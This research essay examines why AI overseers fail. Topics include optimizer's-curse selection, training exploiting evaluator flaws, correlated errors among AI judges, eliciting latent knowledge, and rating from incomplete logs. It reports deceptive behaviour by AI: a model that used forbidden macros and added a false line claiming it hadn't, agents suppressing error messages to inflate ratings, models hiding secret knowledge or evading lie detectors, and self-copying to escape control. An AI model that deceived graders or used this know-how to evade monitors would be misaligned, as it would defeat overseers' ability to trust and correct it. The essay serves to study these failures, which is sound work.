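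The danger comes from rare, large errors. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a trap, meaning that the overseer rates it above any ordinary action but it is disastrous for a reason that neither the overseer nor the agent knows. An agent that submits the top-rated action will submit a trap whenever its search includes one.

| Options searched | Average overstatement if all are equally good (standard deviations) | Chance that the search includes a trap |
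|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | nearly 100% |

An engineer comparing four options by hand would almost never encounter a trap, even though she rates them no more accurately. The overseer is equally ignorant either way, but the search makes a rare mistake common. This is the best case for Christiano's side of the exchange.

*best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* reports a similar result. A weak classifier rated several attempts at each maths problem, and the experimenter kept the highest-rated one. As the number of attempts grew, the share of kept answers that were correct often rose and then fell. A few extra attempts give the classifier better answers to choose from, but a great many also give it more chances to overrate a wrong one.

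A calibrated Bayesian overseer avoids the optimizer's curse. She combines her impression of each action with accurate knowledge of how good such actions tend to be and how unreliable her impressions are. If she knows that all 1,000 actions are equally good, she ignores her impressions and gives them all the same rating. If true values and errors both follow standard normal distributions, she knows that, on average, half of any impression is error. She therefore rates an action that gives an impression of 4.6 at 2.3, which is what such actions are worth on average, whereas a noisy rater would report 4.6. Picking the action with the top rating doesn't lead her to overestimate it on average, because she has already allowed for error in every rating.

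This overseer meets the premise of honest rating, unlike the noisy rater. Anyone who knows how many options the agent searched can predict that the noisy rater's rating of the winning option is too high.

But the overseer's protection depends on how well she knows the size of her own errors. If she thinks they are half as large as they are, she reduces each impression by only a fifth. Her top rating is then too high by about 0.4 with four options, and by about 1.4 with 1,000. A miscalibration that hardly matters when someone compares a few options alone can therefore matter a good deal when an agent searches many options for her. Traps are even harder to guard against, because she would need to know how common they are among actions that nobody has tried.

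An agent can also search less greedily. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-rated tenth of some ordinary range of actions, instead of taking the best one. If one action in 1,000 is a trap and the traps are rated highest, a quantilizer picks a trap 1% of the time, while an agent that takes the best of 1,000 randomly drawn actions does so 63% of the time. More generally, choosing from the top tenth makes any harm at most ten times as likely as choosing at random from the whole range. Wei Dai worried that quantilizers give up the best plans, so a rival's agent that took the best plan would outperform them. The guarantee is also weak if the ordinary actions are themselves dangerous.

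### Flaws that training finds

In the cases so far, the agent does the searching. Wei Dai pointed out that training is also a search, and that it can find a flaw in the overseer's judgment without the agent ever thinking about the overseer. Christiano had hoped to protect the ratings by making the overseer smarter than the agent and letting it see some of the agent's thinking, so that it could spot the agent planning an attack. In Wei Dai's scenario, the agent follows a line of thought on an unrelated topic because training rewarded it for doing so, and that line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation without the agent planning an attack.

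Suppose an agent writes maintenance reports, and one report in 100 includes a temperature table. The overseer's software wrongly counts the table as proof of an inspection and rates the report too highly. If each round of training raises the odds of including a table by 10%, half of the reports will have one after about 48 rounds. The agent never learns that the table raises its ratings. Equipment would go uninspected, and an overseer who read all of the agent's thoughts would find only a habit of including temperature tables.

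The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that the concern was real and suggested inspecting the agent's history. If such a flaw takes a certain number of training steps to exploit, an overseer built from an earlier version of the agent, with extra help, could examine every version since then and retrain from just before the problem began. Hubinger also thought it would be fine for the overseer to be merely unsure about a model, because developers could keep retraining until the model was easier to understand. He expected the training process to be much dumber than the model, and therefore expected the most worrying attacks to come from the model itself.

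Wei Dai objected that a dumb process with enough computing power might eventually find every flaw, and that future training methods might be smarter. Hubinger answered that training should still be slow and continuous enough for overseers to catch problems as they develop, and said he would be fairly surprised if that changed. He admitted that exactly what the overseer should look for was still a very open question.

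In another reply, the one closest to the claim about matching knowledge, Hubinger said that many natural attacks exploit something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, and that an overseer who knows everything the model knows would stop those attacks. That seems right, but in Wei Dai's scenario neither the agent nor the overseer knows about the flaw, so giving the overseer all of the agent's knowledge wouldn't reveal it. Inspecting the agent's history seems more promising, because an overseer can see a sudden growth in temperature tables even if they can't yet explain it.

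### Overseers that share the agent's blind spots

A third party might notice a consequence that both the agent and the overseer have missed, but only if it has different blind spots. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If an agent perceives two situations identically when it encounters them separately, it will report the same things about itself in both, so its reports can't reveal that the situations differ. Only an observer that can tell the two apart can reveal the blind spot. For example, if a cracked power line and an intact one give the same sensor reading, a second overseer with the same sensor won't help detect the crack.

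AI overseers seem to share a good many blind spots with the systems they judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often pairs of language models give the same answer, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

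The adjusted measure of agreement is zero when models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher when their mistakes overlap. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models might deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but all remained statistically significant. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on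 a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI overseers will become more likely to share the mistakes of the models they oversee, just as people find those mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI overseers. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and found a correlation. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

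Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much the same in larger collections of models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have done so 33% of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models again had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

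Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers and its overseer would also get 50 of those questions wrong. If the overseer accepts any answer that matches its own, it would pass about 17 of the mistakes if their wrong answers matched at the random rate, and 30 if they matched at the rate on the smaller leaderboard. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models in this way. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they were mistaken themselves.

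These tests are about known facts, while an overseer mostly has to foresee things. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts leaves about 85% of the error variance of a single one, compared with 47% at a correlation of 0.2.

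That correlation probably overstates how much the models share particular misconceptions. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who said 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors because neither could tell what would happen. The range for people also comes from earlier research, not from these questions. But the distinction may not matter much to an overseer, since asking a second model adds little whether the two are misled in the same way or equally uninformed.

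The Metaculus community as a whole had about half the error score of the best model, so some of what the models failed to predict was foreseeable. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the forecasters could follow the news while a question was open and the models were given only the question's text.

Choosing a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading tasks. The two kinds made correlated errors, even at each vendor's higher tier. Language models that were told to watch for two known weaknesses of one decision model still repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Shared training data or disagreement among the human graders who supplied the labels might explain some of this, but the results can't separate these causes, and they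 cover only two decision models.

Shared errors can also make oversight look better than it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that if an AI checker fails in the same ways as the AI whose work it checks, the measured proportion of verified work can hold steady while the work gets less reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a related problem with research. If AI agents write a hundred safety studies, each with an honestly reported margin of error, anyone who combines them as though they were independent will be overconfident, because the same mistake may run through all of them.

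Consequences that neither the agent nor the overseer foresees complicate the claim that an overseer only needs to know what the agent knows. The easiest way to give an overseer that knowledge is to build both from the same model, as Christiano suggested, but the overseer then shares nearly all of the agent's ignorance too. An overseer that has the agent's knowledge and also learned from other data, or works with people who have experience the model lacks, would know more and share less of that ignorance.

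### Precautions that need no specific prediction

Even if nobody can say what will go wrong, an overseer can favour actions that have fewer ways to go wrong. One approach penalises side effects in general, so designers don't have to list every harmful one.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If s is the current state, s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and there are N possible states, the penalty is

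d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, and a larger β makes it more cautious. Suppose a warehouse has ten possible arrangements, all within easy reach. If a robot pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out, four of the arrangements become impossible, so the robot loses 0.4β. It loses nothing by leaving the crate in the middle of the floor, so it will do that if the two positions are otherwise equally good.

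The main objection is that nobody can list the states of the real world, let alone work out how easy each one is to reach. Even an approximation would require specifying which states matter. Otherwise, losing one arrangement of gravel counts as much as losing an arrangement in which a particular person is alive.

Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a list of other goals the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The reward becomes

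R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where "nothing" means doing nothing for one step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three other goals, which the agent could achieve to the value of 10, 6 and 4 if it did nothing, and 10, 1 and 7 if it acted. The changes are 0, 5 and 3, so the penalty is λ × 8/20, or 0.4λ. The gain of 3 counts just as much as a loss would, because the method is also meant to discourage the agent from acquiring power.

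The extra goals need not resemble anything people want. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a grid game in which careless moves can wreck patterns that have nothing to do with the agent's task. An agent with a single, randomly generated extra goal avoided many side effects and still completed its tasks, with a modest loss in performance. But SafeLife is far simpler than a power grid. The method's main weakness is that it measures what the agent can do rather than what happens to people. Poisoning a well doesn't make a robot any worse at stacking boxes, so the method penalizes the poisoning only if one of the robot's extra goals depends on clean water.

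Both methods spare the designers from listing harms, but they also require the agent to predict how its action will change what it can reach or achieve. If the robot doesn't predict that the crate will stick in the corner, it expects no penalty for pushing the crate there. The methods therefore work best on changes that the agent predicts but nobody thought to call bad. When neither the agent nor the overseer foresees a consequence, the methods can help only to the extent that actions with large foreseen effects also tend to have large unforeseen ones. That seems plausible for building a dam, but less so for releasing a small amount of an unfamiliar chemical.

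An overseer can also prefer actions that people can undo. Suppose a reversible plan is worth 8 and an irreversible one 10, and each has a 5% chance of causing an unforeseen harm that subtracts 100 from its value. If people always notice in time to undo the reversible plan, the harm subtracts only 10. The reversible plan is then worth 7.5 on average, and the irreversible one 5. The overseer needs to know roughly how often plans of this sort go wrong, but doesn't need to foresee how they will go wrong.

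Reversibility helps only if someone notices the harm in time. If people do so only 30% of the time, the reversible plan is worth about 4.4, less than the irreversible one. The judgment that a plan can be undone is also a prediction, and it can be wrong for the same reason as any other. Countries could stop making chlorofluorocarbons within years, but the gases already in the air last for decades. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a patient needs surgery tonight.

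Limiting the stakes of each action reduces how much an overseer must foresee about it. Suppose a company wants to install new software in 100 districts of a power grid, and there is a 1% chance of a fault that would black out every district that has it. Installing it everywhere at once carries a 1% chance of blacking out all 100 districts, an average of one district. If the company first installs it in one district and waits a week, which would reveal a fault 90% of the time, the average falls to about 0.11 districts, even if nobody knows what the fault might be.

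Waiting does little about harms that take years to appear, and an overseer who waits may fall behind competitors who don't. A limit on each action also fails if many small actions add up. An agent that runs a power plant might gradually gain influence over things outside it, in steps that each look minor. If this happens slowly, its overseers may see measurable effects and intervene. If the agent could escape their control in a few steps, for example by copying itself to another computer, the stakes were never low. The overseer therefore has to know which few actions could do irreparable damage in order to set the limit, and the limit won't stop an action that neither party recognises as one of them.

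## Why a more capable overseer can still know less about a particular action

An overseer can be better than an agent at everything and still know less about one of the agent's actions. A tax inspector may understand accounting far better than the shopkeeper whose books she is checking, but only the shopkeeper knows whether the receipts are real, because she can't learn what happened in his shop from her training.

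An AI agent can know more about an action than a more capable overseer does if, while choosing the action, it learned something that the action itself doesn't show. It may have read a document, finished a long calculation, or considered and dropped a safer plan. However capable the overseer is, it needs those particular facts to match the agent's knowledge.

### Informed oversight

In his discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano described informed oversight as working out everything the agent knows about the merits of an action it proposes. This requires less than fully understanding the agent. Christiano gave the example of linear regression, a standard way of fitting a straight line to data. It finds the line much faster than a person could by hand, but it probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks, so an overseer would have nothing to extract from it.

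Christiano had earlier given the example of an agent that makes original art. The overseer may be a superb judge of colour and composition, but she can't tell from the canvas alone whether the agent invented the picture or copied an obscure one she has never seen. If the agent looked up other artworks in an external memory, she can check which ones. The problem is much harder if training has stored the features of a particular picture in the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how its network behaves, because then she has no list of consulted works to inspect. Christiano thought there might be some way to recover the information, but also that there might be inherent limits on what people can safely delegate.

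### Answers that are hard to judge

Two puzzles from jessicat show how a more capable overseer can be unable to judge an agent's action. The first uses a Sudoku, a grid to be filled so that no digit repeats in any row, column or box. Suppose the grid is so large that solving it takes a lot of computing, and has so few clues that many solutions exist. The agent finds a complete solution but submits only the top half. The overseer wants to reward the agent only if the rest of the grid can be completed. She can solve the puzzle herself, perhaps faster than the agent did, but her solution will almost certainly have a different top half, so it won't help her determine whether the agent's half can be completed.

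The other puzzle uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Suppose a string is good if SHA-256 produces it from some input consisting of the digits 111 followed by 100 more binary digits. The agent picks such an input, runs the function and submits the result. The overseer could produce a thousand good strings in a moment, but to find out whether this one is good, she might have to try every possible input. At a billion billion inputs a second, that would take about 40,000 years.

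In both cases, the agent can easily settle the matter by showing the completed grid or revealing the input, either of which the overseer can check quickly. She can also announce that she will score unproved answers zero. An agent that has a proof will then show it, so an agent that shows nothing probably has none.

The rule about strings can also be reversed, so that a string is bad if it came from an input of that kind and good otherwise. An honest agent tosses a coin 256 times and submits the result. A dishonest one runs the function on a secret input, and its string looks just as random. Revealing that input would prove the string bad, but the honest agent can't easily prove its string good, because it would have to rule out every possible input. If the overseer gives unproved strings a zero, she also punishes honest agents. If she gives them an average rating, an agent that knows its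 string is bad can get that rating by not revealing the input.

A reply to jessicat's entry distinguished answers that the agent can prove good from answers that it could only prove bad. Proofs of badness are harder to obtain because they lower the rating of the agent that has them. The painting is an example of the second kind. The picture it copies would prove that it isn't original, but proving that it is original would require going through everything the agent has ever seen. A picture that may contain a hidden message is another example. The overseer can't tell a picture with a hidden message from one without, so it has to rate them alike.

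Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, as the reply noted, so the hard part is getting the negative ones. A drug company can show a regulator the trial in which its drug worked, but it can't produce a document proving that it has no unpublished trial in which patients died. jessicat considered making the agent choose its string provably at random, which would rule out a secret input, but this doesn't seem to generalise because few useful actions are random. Another approach, debate, has a second AI look for the negative arguments.

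### Where the agent's extra knowledge comes from

One participant in the discussion with Christiano compared the agent to a lobbyist dealing with a politician. Wei Dai objected that a lobbyist knows more details than the politician and has more time to think about the issue, whereas Christiano's overseer would see everything the agent sees and have more computing power.

Christiano answered that the agent learns during training. Reasoning well about the world helps an agent take good actions, so training leads it to pick up patterns in the data that improve its reasoning. The overseer can study the same data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that her methods would capture everything the agent had learned. Wei Dai suggested that the agent has a kind of memory of its past training, while the overseer starts each rating from the same state of knowledge.

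An overseer can therefore see everything the agent sees and still know less than the agent does. Christiano gave the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses a connection and still learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks harmless can do great damage. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera images and laser range measurements to a human. She has all the drone's data but can't interpret the laser measurements, so the drone may have a much better idea of the size and distance of the objects around it.

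Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action she doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well even though it is hard to discover why, and an overseer who rejects them all will fall behind competitors who don't. He also doubted that anyone could apply the rule consistently, since every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that she doesn't, and she can't rule out the ones she hasn't thought of. These are good reasons not to apply the rule to every action, but they are weaker for the few actions that could do irreparable damage, where the added safety may be worth some lost performance.

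### Rewarding explanations

An overseer could also reward the agent for telling her what it knows. Christiano raised the possibility of basing an agent's reward on the rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, pointed out that this fails when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the overseer would give a copied painting 8 points if she didn't know it was copied, but only 1 if she did, and she adds up to 3 points for an explanation. An agent that copies a painting then gets 8 points if it says nothing and at most 4 if it explains what it did.

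Raising the reward for confessing can make copying a painting more rewarding than creating one. Suppose a copy is worth 1 point and a full confession earns 10, for a total of 11. An original painting worth 8 might leave little to explain and earn only 2 more points, for a total of 10. The agent then does best to copy a painting and write a fascinating account of how it did so. The reply to jessicat's entry similarly warned that an agent rewarded for information will choose actions that have a lot of information to reveal.

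Saunders proposed that the overseer rate each action before reading its explanation, using all the explanations she has read before, and reward the explanation only for information that is new to her. With the original 3-point reward for an explanation, the agent gets 11 points in total the first time it copies a painting and explains how. When it tries the trick again, she recognises it and gives 1 point for the painting and nothing for the explanation, so an original painting now earns more. The agent also has no reason to save a trick for later, as long as training treats each painting as a separate task.

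How much an explanation helps the overseer depends partly on whether it applies to more than one action. An agent that says "I copied this picture" reveals only one forgery, but the overseer would know where to look for others if it said "I look for pictures that exist only in old exhibition catalogues". Some tricks may have no general explanation. The agent also has few chances to learn to explain well, because it earns the full reward only once for each type of explanation. Saunders acknowledged that an agent might learn to deceive the overseer some time before it learned to explain how, and that the overseer couldn't detect the deception in the meantime.

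The scheme also rewards a bad action the first time the agent tries it. This matters less if the overseer, after fixing the rating, reads the explanation before deciding whether to allow the action.

### Large penalties for rare detection

Police who catch few speeding drivers can still deter the rest with large fines. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applied this idea to AI agents, quoting Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that a punishment must be heavier the less certain it is. The overseer's check needs to catch forbidden actions only some of the time, provided the penalty is inversely proportional to the chance of detection.

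Suppose an agent writes essays using a library of 10,000 books, and the overseer has time to compare each essay with 100 books chosen at random. If the agent copied from one book, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Let G be what the agent gains from copying undetected and P the penalty if she catches it. On average, copying is worth

0.99G − 0.01P,

which is negative only if P is more than 99 times G. If an undetected copy earns 10 points, the penalty must exceed 990. The attraction of this scheme is that the overseer usually never learns which book the agent copied. The agent knows, and that is enough to deter it.

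Saunders assumed that the agent understands how the rewards work. An agent that learns only from experience could copy 50 essays and still have a 61% chance of never being penalized. Some checks also succeed too rarely to be useful. With the random-looking string, the overseer has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of guessing the secret input. The penalty would have to exceed 10³⁰ times the gain, and no training run would ever include a case where she imposed it.

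False alarms can also deter honest writing. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and an honest essay earns 10 points when it passes. If the check wrongly flags one honest essay in 1,000, an honest essay is worth about 9 points on average. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the average falls to −0.1, and the agent does better to write nothing. When copied and honest essays earn the same, a penalty can make copying a loss and honest writing a gain only if the check flags copied essays more often than honest ones. A check that catches only 1% of copied essays must therefore wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest ones.

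An agent that doesn't know an action is forbidden has no reason to avoid it, just as it has no reason to avoid a harm it doesn't foresee. An agent that thinks an action might be forbidden can develop odd preferences. Saunders imagined one that must choose whether to analyse a work of Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. It chooses the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that its essay might accidentally resemble several existing books.

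Such an agent also has a reason to prefer actions whose faults would be hard to find. Suppose it could write on either of two topics, with a 2% chance of accidental copying on each, and the check would catch 10% of copying on one topic and 1% on the other. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected penalty is 2 points on the topic that is easier to check and 0.2 on the harder one, so the agent prefers the harder one. Saunders suggested basing each penalty on the chance of detecting that particular action. A penalty of 100 on the easier topic and 1,000 on the harder one would make the expected penalty 0.2 on both. He conceded that an overseer would rarely know these chances. If she used low estimates to be safe, the penalties would still deter deliberate copying but would only partly remove the agent's preference for actions that are harder to check.

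### Eliciting latent knowledge

If rewards and penalties can't make the agent reveal what it knows, an overseer might extract the knowledge from the agent's network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, illustrates this problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices in combinations too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

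A sequence of actions can produce a good video by keeping the diamond safe, swapping it for a fake, or tampering with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on always having enough to detect such tricks. They observed that the system must in some sense know about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. The owner only needs a truthful answer to a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

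An obvious plan is to train an extra part of the network, called a reporter, to answer such questions using what the rest of the network has worked out. People can supply the right answers for simple cases they fully understand and hope the reporter stays truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" answers with what the system knows to be true. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

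| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases reliably, and both reporters get them right. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and people can't label that case correctly. If they include it in the training data, they will label it wrongly, which favours the human simulator. Even if they leave it out, nothing in the data favours the direct translator.

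The direct translator may also be harder to learn, because the system may not represent the world in human terms. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the system might record what is at each point in space. The reporter would then have to translate the system's description into the person's. This is simple enough for the diamond's location, but it may not be for less tangible things.

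Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem was hard. Early that year, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions.

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved two results about why it is hard to train an agent to answer honestly, which they defined as reporting what the agent considers most probable. First, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that gets the highest possible reward in all circumstances will reproduce those mistakes, so it can't be honest. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may still produce one that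 simulates the evaluator.

The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It applies only to methods that judge agents purely by their behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the network or favour honest agents in some other way. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the problem of translating between their different variables.

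One way to favour honesty might be to use the agent's skill at simulating evaluators. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how reliable its evaluator was, and afterwards asked it to answer as though the evaluator were ideal. In one small experiment, the model judged users' answers to one-digit additions, and training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible, the model wrongly agreed 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked well in only six of nine runs. It is also unclear how far it would extend beyond arithmetic, because a model asked to imagine an ideal evaluator might still imagine one who believes the camera.

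### Reading what models know

Looking inside the network has become much more practical since 2021, but when a model has no reason to hide anything, the overseer may only need to ask. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its answers. It reports that for the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, while weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

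*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) presents a method for detecting knowledge that a model hides. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. The method gives a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its internal activity which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method had a balanced accuracy of 70% to 87%, where guessing would give 25%, and it kept working when models concealed the answer. But the right answer has to be among the candidates, and an overseer can't include a consequence they have never thought of.

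An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activity, so it doesn't need such a list. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried one on a model they had trained to make users guess a secret word that the model itself never said. The oracle revealed both the word and the model's goal.

It can be hard to tell whether an oracle is reading a model's knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, which an overseer could have done herself. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which an oracle trained on the internal activity of a model that is hiding a word learns not to report that word. The overseer then can't rely on the oracle to reveal what the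 model is hiding.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words, and another to rebuild the state from the description. The more accurate the rebuilt state, the higher the reward for the description, so nobody has to know beforehand what the state means.

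One example comes close to a hidden consequence. A training task told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros in some code. The model used one anyway and added a line to the code stating that it hadn't. It wrote nothing about deceiving anyone, but descriptions of its internal states presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. An overseer who relied on that line to rate the code would have been wrong, but reading the descriptions could have alerted her.

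However, the descriptions often contain false details, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than specifics, and to confirm important findings by other means. The rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so a description could omit an important fact. No one can check a description of a model's beliefs against the beliefs themselves, so the researchers could only test whether the descriptions changed as expected, for example by mentioning tests more often when the model was being tested.

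Reading a model's internal activity isn't always the best way to uncover what it is hiding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested several methods on models trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Methods that read internal activity helped, but the most effective ones supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write free-form answers, ten simple features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe of internal activity can. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model held information missing from its visible answer.

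Developers may also want to use these tools in training, by penalising a model when a detector catches it lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. The detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true, but it also relied somewhat on irrelevant cues, which a person could exploit by writing an answer by hand. Training might also lead a model to produce such answers.

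The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to find a method that would work even in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing that running it wouldn't. If a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way, an overseer couldn't uncover them by reading the finished network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. It also discusses mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when the video from the vault looks normal because someone tampered with the camera. It reports that nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why networks perform well at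 all.

One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation of a network's good performance may leave out what an overseer most needs to know about, the network's scheming, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

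Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he put the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

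## What happens when models are trained by evaluators who see or understand less

Nobody has solved informed oversight, but developers still train models. The people who rate a model's work usually see only part of what it did and have a few minutes to judge it. Training on these ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards whatever looks good to the raters.

### Rating an agent from an incomplete log

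In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what this training produces when the agent sees everything and the evaluator doesn't. In their model, the evaluator compares the visible records of two attempts at a task, estimates how good each attempt was, and tends to prefer the one with the higher estimate. The training procedure wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With enough comparisons, it selects the agent whose attempts get the highest estimates on average, regardless of how good the attempts actually are.

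She overestimates some attempts and underestimates others. Averaged over everything an agent does,

estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Suppose training selects an agent that gets higher ratings than the best possible agent but does worse work. By this equation, the evaluator must overestimate the selected agent more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as getting higher ratings than the best agent while being overestimated more. They define overjustification as doing worse work than the best agent while being underestimated less. An overjustifying agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

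Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything, or even to know that an evaluator exists.

In their main example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only a log of messages. The first installation works and is worth 1 point. The second adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails, for a total of 11 or −4. The agent can also suppress the error message from a failure, which subtracts another point and brings the total to −5. When the log has no message about the second installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the first or hid a failure.

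Suppose the second installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or a hidden failure. She rates a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. An agent that fails openly gets −4, so it gains 2 points by hiding the failure.

Now suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the first. The evaluator has become suspicious and thinks that nine in ten silent logs conceal a failure. She rates a silent log at −4.4, even when an honest agent has simply stopped. The agent gets a better rating if it openly attempts the second installation, even though it will probably fail, because the evaluator can see from the error message that it isn't hiding anything.

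| | Stop after the first | Try the second openly | Try the second and hide any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works half the time: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Works half the time: rating | −2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
| Works one time in ten: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Works one time in ten: rating | −4.4 | **−2.5** | −2.9 |

In Lang and colleagues' simulation, training selected the actions with the highest ratings, shown in bold. The evaluator's suspicion stopped the deceptive inflation but caused overjustification instead.

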